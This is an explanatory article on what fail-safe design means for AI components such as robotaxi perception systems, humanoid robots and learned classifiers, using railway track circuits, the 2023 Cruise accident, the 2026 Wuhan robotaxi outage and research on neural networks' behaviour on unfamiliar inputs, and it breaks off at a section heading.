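# Fail-safe behaviour in AI components

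## What does it mean for a component to fail safe?

A system fails safe if a breakdown in one of its parts leaves it in a condition that harms no one. The idea is old in engineering. Lift brakes clamp onto the guide rails when the cable goes slack, and in many nuclear reactors electromagnets hold up the control rods, so a power cut drops the rods into the core and stops the chain reaction. Engineers are now expected to make AI components fail safe too. These are parts of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than written instructions. Some are neural networks that recognise pedestrians or obstacles for a vehicle or a robot. Others are agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps by calling software tools, such as ones that send email or delete files. The railway track circuit, which has failed safe for about 150 years, is a good standard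 for judging them.

Signal engineers divide a railway line into sections called blocks and normally let one train at a time into each. A battery at one end of the block drives a small current along one rail, through the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end, and back along the other rail. The current magnetises the coil, which holds the switch up, and the signal at the entrance can show green only while the switch is up. When a train enters the block, its wheels and axles join the two rails and the current takes that easier path. The coil loses its magnetism, the switch drops, and the signal goes to red. A snapped wire, a broken rail or a dead battery also turns the signal red, because it stops the current through the coil.

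William Robinson, the American engineer who installed this design in Pennsylvania in 1872, had first tried the opposite one. In his earlier circuit, the signal showed "clear" when it received no power, so a broken wire gave the same signal as an empty block. Robinson then reversed the circuit so that "clear" required a current, which meant that a broken wire stopped trains, although wires broke as often as before.

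American law has since required this arrangement for nearly all signal circuits that affect safety. Under *Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations, when a circuit is interrupted, whatever it controls must go into its most restrictive condition. A signal, for example, must show its most restrictive aspect whenever the track relay has lost its current (Code of Federal Regulations, 1996). The rules for computer-based signalling state the principle more generally. Before giving a train permission to proceed, the equipment must check that every required condition is present, not just that no failure has been detected, and it must keep checking for as long as the permission lasts.

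This works because the designers knew how the circuit could fail. It has few parts, each part can break in few ways, and nearly all of those ways end in a loss of current. The exceptions, which railway engineers call wrong-side failures, are also well known. Relay contacts can jam or weld together. Rust, sand or leaves can insulate the wheels from the rails, so that the circuit does not detect the train. Stray electrical signals can keep the relay energized while the track is occupied, as happened before the 2009 Washington Metro collision. Engineers deal with these failures one at a time, with special contact materials or extra detectors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a railroad does not break the rule on train detection when sand, rust or grease prevents the circuit from detecting a train, but where it knows of such conditions it must protect trains by other means.

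### Names for failure behaviour

Engineers have used "fail-safe" and related terms loosely. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found many publications on automated driving that did not define the terms, and others whose definitions overlapped. Their taxonomy starts from the safe state, a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a safe state can involve some danger as long as the risk stays below a threshold that people accept. When an automated vehicle cannot continue, it aims for a stopped or stable condition called a minimal risk condition. The risk in that condition may still exceed the threshold, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) also stress in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*.

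The scheme classifies a system by whether it can stay in a safe state under a particular combination of faults *f*, whether it still provides its function, and how well. The first two criteria determine the operability *o(f)*, which is 1 if the system is in a safe state and still working, 0 if it is in a safe state but no longer working, and −1 otherwise. If the function continues, comparing the available performance with the nominal performance, which a fault-free system should deliver, shows whether performance is full or reduced.

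| Term | Safe state kept? | Function continues? | Performance | *o(f)* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better | 1 |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Below nominal | 1 |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | None | 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Possibly | Any | −1 |

A car engine's limp-home mode is fail-degraded because it lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed. A railway track circuit is fail-safe because, when it fails, traffic on the block stops and trains wait.

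Stolte and colleagues leave out another common term, fail-silent, partly because silence is only one of many defined states a component can fall into, and partly because sudden silence from a component that normally never stops is itself a kind of output. The term is still useful for describing a component that gives either correct output or none, which keeps the rest of the system from acting on false information. Whether the silence is safe depends on the rest of the system. If a vehicle's only camera network goes silent on a motorway, the vehicle can't see the road while travelling at full speed.

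The effect of a component's failure depends on the rest of the system. For example, if a fault in an electronic steering system with two motors makes motor A go limp, so that it neither steers nor resists, motor A by itself has failed safe. The steering system is fail-operational if motor B alone can supply all the steering force that the specification requires, and fail-degraded if motor B supplies less than that but enough to steer safely. If motor B is too weak even for that, the system is fail-unsafe, even though motor A failed safe. A claim that an AI component is fail-safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the system around the component.

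The label "fail-safe" also doesn't hold for every fault. Stolte and colleagues tie each term to a stated combination of faults, and they cite a similar rule from the International Atomic Energy Agency, that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. Ten distinct faults can occur in 1,024 combinations, counting the case of no fault, and a single combination that the design does not cover invalidates a claim about the whole system. Car makers often shorten the list greatly by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time, and that assumption then becomes part of the claim.

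### Safety and reliability

A component is reliable if it seldom fails, but a system is safe only if it does no unacceptable harm, even when a component fails. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on building software with machine learning, illustrates the difference with an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas above a set pressure can make even a thin-walled tank safe.

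Much work on AI safety in vehicles and products tries to make failures less frequent. A pedestrian detector with better training data misses fewer people, which reduces risk because risk depends on both how often harm occurs and how bad it is. But each remaining miss is as dangerous as before. The chapter recommends treating every learned model as an unreliable component and asking what the system does when the model is wrong.

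### Three conditions and a deadline

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom Stolte and colleagues cite, classes a real-time system as fail-safe if it can detect failures, identify a safe state and reach it quickly. He adds that the safe state is a state of the object being controlled, such as a train or car, and not of the computer. His description contains three conditions, and a system that meets only two of them can still hurt someone.

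A component can fail safe only if there is a safe state to enter. A train usually has one, since it is in little danger when stopped behind a red signal, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent.

To fail safe, a system has to detect the malfunction in time. The track circuit needs no extra mechanism for this, because the loss of current is both the malfunction and the sign of it. Most systems need a monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the component while it runs and triggers a fallback, which is what the system does instead of its normal task.

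The way to the safe state has to survive the malfunction. The relay drops when it loses power, so a power failure cannot prevent it from dropping. Designers of more complex systems get the same result by separating the safety system from the routine controls. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes how ATLAS, one of the large particle detectors at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, has a dedicated safety system that can override normal operation and shut equipment down independently. He also argues that safety constrains the path between two states as much as the states themselves. A car standing on the hard shoulder may be safe enough, but it needs working perception to cross a lane of traffic and get there. If perception has failed, so has the way to the safe state. An agent that has to recognise its own mistake and stop itself is in a similar position, since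 its recovery depends on the same model that made the mistake.

"In time" has an exact meaning. The time to detect the malfunction plus the time to react, counted until the system is in its safe state, must be shorter than the time the hazard takes to develop into harm:

*t*(detection) + *t*(reaction) < *t*(hazard)

Railways space their signals so that trains have room to stop safely. The Code of Federal Regulations requires enough distance between signals for a train to stop with ordinary rather than emergency braking. If equipment on the locomotive applies the brakes automatically, it must begin within eight seconds of detecting a more restrictive signal, and the spacing must allow for that delay. At 60 miles an hour, a train travels about 215 metres in eight seconds, before it begins to slow down.

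Road traffic leaves much less time. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian 30 metres ahead whom the perception network has missed. Hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 14 metres. The car covers the other 16 in roughly 1.2 seconds, so within that time something other than the network's own output has to reveal the miss and apply the brakes. With an agent, there can be no time at all between the error and the harm. If it deletes a file that has no backup, the harm is complete when the command runs, so detecting the error helps only before then.

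### Malfunctions with and without a list

"Malfunction" is a broader term than "fault" because it covers any departure from the behaviour the system needs, even when no part has broken. In AI components, malfunctions have three quite different origins.

Wear, heat and radiation can cause random hardware faults. For example, a memory cell that holds part of a neural network may flip from 0 to 1, or a camera cable may work loose. Nobody can predict when a particular fault will happen, but engineers can test many identical parts to estimate how often each kind occurs. The Code of Federal Regulations requires signalling products to remain safe under single hardware failures and under latent failures, which stay unnoticed until a later failure combines with them.

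Systematic faults come from human error in specification, design, coding, installation or maintenance. If a programmer swaps the red and blue channels of the camera image before it reaches the network, every vehicle with that software has the same defect, and it appears whenever the same conditions recur. Spare copies don't help because they have the defect too. An engineer can sometimes find the fault through reviews and tests, because the code violates its specification, and can then fix it.

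The remaining origin is a model that works exactly as its developers built it and gives a wrong output. For example, the chips and code may have no faults, but the network classifies a pedestrian in an unusual costume as part of the background. This is hard to call a systematic fault, even if people chose the training data badly, because there's no specification to compare the model with. Developers use a learned model partly because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. *Safety* questions whether developers can always say what correctness means for such a model. The car industry also has separate standards for faults in electronics and software (ISO 26262) and for functions that fall short without any fault (ISO 21448). Stolte and colleagues wrote their failure terms for the first category and assumed an adequate specification, although their definition of a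 safe state works for both. Applying "fail-safe" to a wrong output from a working model therefore extends the term beyond the cases they defined it for.

Extending the term "fail safe" to AI components matters because engineers normally establish that something fails safe by analysing how its parts can fail. For a circuit of discrete electrical or mechanical parts, the Code of Federal Regulations calls for an analysis of every relevant failure mode of each component, and of the relevant combinations, with all of them mitigated. An engineer can do this for a relay. A neural network may have billions of numerical parameters, but none of them has a failure mode in this sense, because an error arises from all of them together on a particular input. A track circuit also tends to fail by losing current, so its designer can make a loss of current turn the signal red. A classifier's errors don't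 tend towards a safe output in this way. It can wrongly report "clear road" as well as "obstacle", and a wrong answer has the same format as a right one.

Engineers can list a model's wrong outputs, as *Safety* recommends. A pedestrian detector, for example, can miss a person or report one who is not there, and a designer can work out what follows from each error. This is useful, and it may be most of the work needed for a component with only a handful of possible outputs. But it does not identify the inputs that will cause a miss, so the designer cannot arrange for those inputs to lead to a harmless result. With an agent, even the outputs are open-ended, since it can issue any sequence of commands that its tools accept.

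The other objection is that lists in conventional engineering have gaps too. In September 2008 an electrical fault at CERN's Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, and Sakharov recounts that the flow substantially exceeded the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. Rust on the rails is even closer to the AI case, because every part of the track circuit works and the answer is still wrong. After the accident, CERN revised its scenario and its protective measures. Railway engineers know that the circuit detects a train in only one way, so they can ask what might block it. By contrast, a developer who finds one pedestrian that the network misses can add similar images to the training data but learns little about which pedestrian it will miss next.

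Engineers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument divides that main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For an AI component, the evidence that it fails safe cannot be a complete list of the ways the model goes wrong.

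## Is there always a safe state to go to?

Engineers who cannot list all the ways a model can go wrong can still design the system to respond to every suspected malfunction in the same way. For a road vehicle, that response is usually to stop, which puts it in a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available. A train at a red signal is safe partly because the signal behind it keeps the next train away, but a car that stops in a traffic lane has no signal to hold back the vehicles behind it.

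### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Its operator, the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and later filed Exponent's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024).

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both set off across the junction, and a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where the Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles an hour without braking. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which reached her 0.78 seconds after she landed.

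Exponent calculated that this was also the last moment at which braking could have prevented contact. The car began to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). By then its software was no longer tracking her consistently, and it braked because something unidentified was in the road ahead. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Koopman puts more weight on the preceding seconds, when the software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision but did not account for the possibility of one.

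The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. Its next move depended on where the software located the impact, which it worked out from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. Just before contact, the lidar (laser) sensors had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane.

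The car was already in the outermost lane, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a stopping place. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

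A check on wheel rotation stopped the car. The pedestrian's body held the car back and made a front wheel spin, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the mismatch between the wheels' rotation put the car into a degraded state. It stopped three seconds later. Koopman notes that without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

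Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The accident was therefore mostly a malfunction in which a working system gave a wrong output, although the mislabelled map is closer to a systematic fault. If the system had identified the impact correctly, or the map had been labelled correctly, the car would probably have stayed where it was. Its designers had treated leaving the traffic lane as the way to lower the risk, but the manoeuvre relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of a pedestrian.

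Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone under the car, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth blocking the lane. He suspects that public criticism of earlier robotaxis for getting stranded in traffic pushed the designers to prioritise clearing the lane.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis of Apollo Go, the ride service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in their lanes on roads across Wuhan. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) reports that traffic police began receiving calls about immobile cars at around 8:57 p.m. The police gave system failure as the preliminary cause and said that all passengers had got out safely, with no injuries. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by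 'system failure', police say* cites a video in which a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more.

Many of the cars stood in the middle of major roads and elevated highways. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* includes the account of one man who sat for almost two hours on an elevated road with lorries passing on both sides. Neither the SOS button nor the on-screen phone line connected him to anyone. The car then moved to the shoulder, under the control of either its own software or a remote command, so it could still drive.

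Reports conflict on whether the stationary cars caused collisions. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026) says there were none. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from 100 days after the outage, describes several rear-end crashes on the ring roads and other main roads. The police statement, which covers injuries, is compatible with both.

The cause is still unclear. The article in 凤凰网 attributes the halt to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a minimal-risk stop in each car. It gives no source, but passengers recalled customer-service staff also blaming the network. City transport officials promised on 2 April to publish their findings. In July, The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of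 the cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that by September Baidu had still not explained what went wrong or what it had changed.

Regulators acted without a public explanation. Three government bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, met officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review. The authorities also stopped issuing permits in April, so companies could not add driverless cars, start trials or enter new cities. The review ended in late June, and permits resumed gradually in some cities. Apollo Go, which had suspended its Wuhan service the day after the outage, returned in August to outlying, less crowded districts.

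A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, is directly relevant to the suspected cause. According to 凤凰网, it would require an automated driving system to respond sensibly with its own on-board equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and would not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff.

If a lost connection was the cause, each car may have had working cameras, brakes and steering and stopped anyway, because its designers had chosen to make it stop when it lost contact. This is a defensible choice for a single car, since staff can drive out and clear it. When a hundred cars stop at once, the same staff and phone lines have to serve all of them, so each car stands in traffic for longer, and the risk to it grows with the wait.

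### Where a vehicle can stop

Stops of this kind have caused trouble elsewhere, including among Waymo's robotaxis during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) tabulates 11 incident reports from news outlets, city and court documents and a hearing in California. It sorts them by the stage of the driving software that fell short: perception (recognising what is around the car), planning (choosing a path) or control (carrying it out). Control appears in seven reports, planning in six and perception in five. These counts total more than 11 because seven reports are listed under two stages.

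A car can put people at risk by stopping, even if it hits no one. One entry describes about ten robotaxis that stopped together in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and blocked traffic. In Austin, Texas, several cars responded to severe weather by pulling over in places where they partly blocked the road, including on a ramp. Another car in Austin reportedly stopped in the roadway in 2026 and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle on its way to a shooting in which three people died.

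The table shows the kinds of harm that stopping can cause, but not how often they occur. Five of the 11 entries come from the one hearing. Some entries describe a single event and others a recurring problem, and people are more likely to report the stops that cause trouble. The table also includes incidents that are not really about stopping, such as cars that drove through emergency scenes and into fallen wires. It includes the Cruise accident too, though the dragging happened because the car moved.

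These vehicles still had good reason to stop rather than keep driving. Tandon and colleagues accept that slowing and stopping reduce the immediate risk of a crash. A moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so it carries a quarter as much at 25 kilometres an hour as at 50. In the Cruise accident, the first halt was the right response. The harm from dragging began when the software moved the car again, and a second halt kept the dragging from going further. In Wuhan, at least 100 cars stopped on busy roads and the police reported no injuries.

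This evidence is indirect, because nobody files a report on a crash that a stop prevented. A direct test would compare injuries in cars that stopped after a given malfunction with injuries in similar cars that kept driving on the same kinds of road. Without that comparison, it is reasonable to think that stopping is usually safer than driving on when the car can't detect its surroundings, but we can only guess how much it helps on a fast road.

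Whether stopping is safe depends largely on where the car stops and for how long. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, study what happens after a privately owned car stops. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might begin the stopping manoeuvre, including sensor faults, lost radio contact, flash ice and interference by passengers. Once the car has stopped, someone has to decide whether it should stay where it is (on the shoulder, for instance), rejoin the traffic or drive to a better place with reduced function.

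The rules give little guidance on what a vehicle should do once it has reached a minimal risk condition. Under European Union regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave that condition only after a self-check or an operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin find no instructions for a car whose fault persists. They also cite an earlier proposal for judging whether the condition is acceptable, which takes account of how often cars perform the stopping manoeuvre, how risky the stopping position is, and the rate at which stranded cars get moving again. On that measure, stopping on a shoulder for an hour could be acceptable even if stopping in a motorway lane for a minute is not.

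A shoulder is generally a better place to stand than a traffic lane, but a car needs working perception to reach it, whereas stopping in its lane takes little more than brakes and some steering. The five degraded states in the Cruise filing reflect this difference:

| Degraded state | Malfunction | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless hidden fault | Work normally until the end of the shift |
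| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and return to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually on a secondary system while steering out of high-risk areas such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brake quickly to a stop in its lane |

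Stolte and colleagues would call state 1 fail-operational and state 2 fail-degraded. From state 3 on, the car abandons its trip, and the more driving ability it has lost, the fewer places it can stop. For the same car with the same fault, state 5 may be fail-safe on a quiet city street but fail-unsafe on an unlit motorway. The scale also helps only if the car can detect which state it is in. The Cruise car was not in a degraded state before the impact, and it entered one only because its wheels had slipped.

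### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A car at least stays upright when it loses power, but a humanoid robot, which walks on two legs, does not. The emergency-stop button on an industrial robot arm can cut the power because the arm is bolted to the floor. A humanoid's feet can push against the ground but cannot pull on it, and no motor directly holds the body in place above them. The robot stays up by constantly correcting its posture, so if it loses power it falls, perhaps onto someone.

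*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of emergency stop, in which the button starts a fallback controller. This program steers the robot into a stable stance with both feet on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. The stance is the robot's minimal risk condition, but the controller can reach it only from some positions. A robot that has already tipped too far forward, for example, will fall whatever the controller does.

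They define a value for every state *x* of the robot, where a state includes such things as the positions and speeds of its joints:

*V*(*x*) = the probability that a stop begun in state *x* brings the robot to the stable stance within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or overextended joint on the way

The "safe-stoppable envelope" is the set of states for which *V*(*x*) is at least some threshold *α*. If *α* is 0.95, for example, a stop from any state in the envelope has at least a 95% chance of succeeding.

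*V* is impractical to calculate exactly for a machine with so many joints and changing contacts with the ground, and measuring it on real robots would break them. Sun and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate it from simulated stops. They record states that occur while the robot does its normal task, load each one into a simulator, trigger the fallback and note whether the robot reaches the stance safely. Each trial only succeeds or fails, but outcomes vary among similar states, so a network trained to predict them learns to estimate the proportion of successes, which is *V*.

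A robot doing its job well is nearly always in a state from which it can stop, so a random sample contains few failures to learn from. To get more, Sun and colleagues train a first version of the monitor, test it on a separate set of states and find where its errors are largest. They draw part of the next batch from that region and the rest from normal operation, retrain the monitor and repeat. This concentrates the simulations near the edge of the envelope. The most serious error is a false-safe prediction, in which the monitor rates a state as stoppable but the robot would fall. They report fewer of these errors for the same number of simulations, and have run the monitor on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1.

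The monitor can also trigger the fallback itself. It keeps estimating *V* during normal work and stops the robot when the estimate drops below *α*. A high threshold interrupts the robot's work more often, but each stop begins while it is still likely to succeed. The robot therefore has to keep a safe state within reach before anything has gone wrong, as drivers do when they leave a gap to the car in front.

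The envelope is valid only for one fallback controller, one task and one environment. Friction and motors in a simulator differ from real ones. Sun and colleagues vary such properties at random to compensate, but some mismatch may remain. The monitor is also learned, so it has the weaknesses of other learned components. The fallback needs power, sensors and working joints, so a robot whose battery fails still falls.

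### Keeping the function going

An airliner over an ocean may be hours from a runway, so its flight controls have to be fail-operational, or at least fail-degraded. In a modern airliner such as the Airbus A330, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers follow one of several control laws, which are rules for turning stick movements into surface movements.

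Under normal law, the computers treat stick movements as requests for a manoeuvre and limit any that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply. This requires reliable measurements of airspeed and of the wing's angle to the air. When too many sensors or computers fail, the system steps down to alternate law, which keeps only some of these protections. Under direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, with no protections. Each step needs less information and leaves more work to the pilots, who can still fly the aircraft.

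Continuing to work after a failure takes more equipment than stopping does. If two computers do the same calculation and disagree, the disagreement shows that there is an error but not which computer made it, so the safe response is to shut both down, which is enough for a train. To keep working after one wrong output, a system needs either three computers that vote or two self-checking pairs, with the second pair taking over when the first shuts down. Airbus uses self-checking pairs. Each of the A330's five flight control computers has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, which makes the computer fail-silent. Designers must also duplicate power supplies, sensors and hydraulics, because the failure of a part that all the computers share could disable them all. The extra equipment adds weight, cost and maintenance, and it can fail too.

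The expense is unavoidable when losing the function would cause harm before the system could reach a safe state. Aircraft meet this condition for the whole flight, and cars meet it for seconds at a time. A car that brakes gently from 110 kilometres an hour, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 15 seconds and 230 metres to stop, and it has to stay in its lane throughout. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared cuts this to about 4 seconds and 67 metres but gives the driver behind less time to react. A car that fails safe by stopping therefore needs some steering and perception to keep working until it has stopped. The secondary system in Cruise's state 4 was meant to provide this.

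Designers of learned components struggle to find a simpler fallback. In an aircraft, direct law works because it needs almost none of the measurements that normal law depends on, and because a pilot can do the rest. A robotaxi has no pilot, and its backup perception system has to work differently from the original network, because a copy would repeat the same errors. Engineers can prepare and verify a backup manoeuvre in advance. It may cover the few seconds until the car stops, but not the time the car then spends in the lane.

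## What does a neural network do with unfamiliar input?

A railway track circuit has a safe default, because anything that interrupts the current turns the signal red. A neural network would be much easier to make safe if it similarly gave a harmless output for every input unlike its training data. Engineers call these inputs out-of-distribution. For example, an image of snow falling at night is out-of-distribution for a perception network trained only on daytime photographs.

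Two results on unfamiliar input seem to contradict each other. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network becomes almost certain of its answer when the input is far enough from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in experiments for *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions often drift towards one fixed output, usually an unconfident one.

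### Confidence far from the data

A classifier computes a score *f* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

probability of class *k* = *e*^(*f*ₖ) / (the sum of *e*^(*f*ᵣ) over all classes *r*)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives the leading class a probability of 73%, a lead of 3 gives it 95%, and a lead of 10 gives it 99.995%.

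The proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so it is either on or off. As long as the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so every score is a linear function of the input. A network with finitely many units has finitely many on-off patterns. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a region with flat sides and no dents.

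Multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line can't re-enter a region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that region, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit, and the probability of that class approaches 100%. This holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, which would make their scores rise at the same rate.

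Suppose a network classifies moving objects as pedestrians or cyclists by speed alone, and its training data end at 8 metres per second. Above 5 metres per second, none of its units switch on or off, and the cyclist score exceeds the pedestrian score by the speed minus 4. At 7 metres per second the difference is 3, so the network classifies the object as a cyclist with 95% confidence, which is reasonable. For a car passing at 30 metres per second the difference is 26, so the network again chooses cyclist and assigns pedestrian a probability of about one in 200 billion. The difference keeps growing in a straight line because that line fitted the training data and nothing in training made it bend at higher speeds.

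Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values in images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median multiplier needed was only 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits, and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and cars. Extra training to give low confidence on noise raised the CIFAR-10 median to 45.3, but a large enough multiplier still always produced high confidence.

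Most of these multiplied images are not valid, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to photographs. But when the researchers cut the multiplied noise back to valid pixel values, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

Some inputs, such as time, have no natural maximum. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to networks that forecast the course of the disease. It reports that forecasts can reach their limiting behaviour just a few years beyond the observed data, which is soon enough to matter to a patient.

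Many current networks use smoother units than ReLUs, such as GELU, which is standard in language models. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small GELU networks to square numbers between −3 and 3. Given 200, one returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. In 14 of 15 such networks, the output grew without limit in both directions. The networks were tiny and predicted a number rather than a class, but the results show that replacing ReLUs with GELUs doesn't remove the problem.

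A different change, layer normalisation, does limit the size of the output. It rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, so a larger input no longer produces larger signals further on. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such step keeps the expected output within a fixed bound, however far the input is from the training data. The proof is for infinitely wide networks, but small real networks behaved similarly. Their outputs levelled off with the step and continued along a straight line without it. The paper gives the example of a network that sets the voltages of a robot arm from camera images and receives brighter pixels than it did in training. A bound would rule out extreme voltages, but an ordinary voltage at the wrong moment can also drive the arm into someone.

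### Drift towards a constant

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. The best choice would be whatever output gave the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Kang and colleagues call this the optimal constant solution:

*f*\* = the constant *f* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the correct answers to the *N* training examples and *L* is the loss. For an ordinary classifier, *f*\* assigns each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so 10% each if ten classes are equally common. For a network that predicts a number together with its uncertainty, *f*\* is the average answer with a wide margin of error.

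They hypothesise that predictions move towards *f*\* as inputs become less like the training data. They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. Some changes to the inputs were artificial, such as blur added to photographs of faces. Others were natural, with sketches in place of photographs, skin images of patients from other countries, and product reviews by other customers. The networks included convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and a transformer, the design behind language models. The researchers trained them with three loss functions, for choosing a class, predicting the reward for each possible action, and predicting a number with its uncertainty.

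"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" measured unfamiliarity by training a simple model to tell the new data from the training data. For all three losses tested, the easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's predictions generally were to *f*\*, the best constant prediction for the training data. The uncertainty predicted by the number-predicting networks rose, so the outputs were not just shrinking towards zero.

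This happens because each layer multiplies the incoming signal by its weights and then adds fixed numbers called biases, and training tunes the weights to a fairly small set of patterns that are common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns less well, so the multiplication produces a weaker signal, which weakens further in later layers. By the end, the biases determine most of the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated a network's output with the signal into one of its last layers set to zero, the result was close to *f*\*. They also derived parts of this mechanism mathematically for simplified ReLU networks.

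This resembles the track circuit, in which a lost signal also leaves a fixed default. But the network's signal does not always weaken. Adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, moved a digit classifier's predictions further from *f*\* than normal digits did, and the internal signals grew stronger. A network that estimated people's ages behaved as expected when the photographs were blurred, but its estimates rose further and further when random specks were added. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

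### Strong and weak signals

The size of the internal signals can account for both results. Multiplying every pixel value in an image by ten keeps the pattern but scales it up, so units that responded to the pattern respond more strongly. Rotating or blurring an image changes the pattern, and the units usually respond more weakly. Hein and colleagues followed inputs along a line on which the signals grow without limit, while most of the shifts in the later experiments weakened the signals. The exceptions, the adversarial digits and the speckled faces, also fit this explanation because they strengthened the signals.

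Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results slightly differently. They point out that softmax outputs are bounded and that normalisation limits internal signals, whereas a network that outputs an unrestricted number has neither constraint. That explains the difference for networks that predict numbers, but it isn't enough for classifiers, because a probability that can't exceed 100% can still settle just below it, as the theorem predicts.

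The drift can also be too small to help. In the 2018 measurements, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs of its own ten classes and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of them. The drift hypothesis predicts this fall, but a complete return to the default would have lowered confidence to 10%. A vehicle that braked only when confidence dropped below 50% would have kept driving in most such cases.

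Designers seldom know which kind of unfamiliar input to expect, though knowing would help. Fog probably weakens the signals that a pedestrian produces. A photograph of a cyclist on the back of a lorry may produce signals as strong as those from a real cyclist, so there is no reason to expect the network's answer to have low confidence.

### What sets the default

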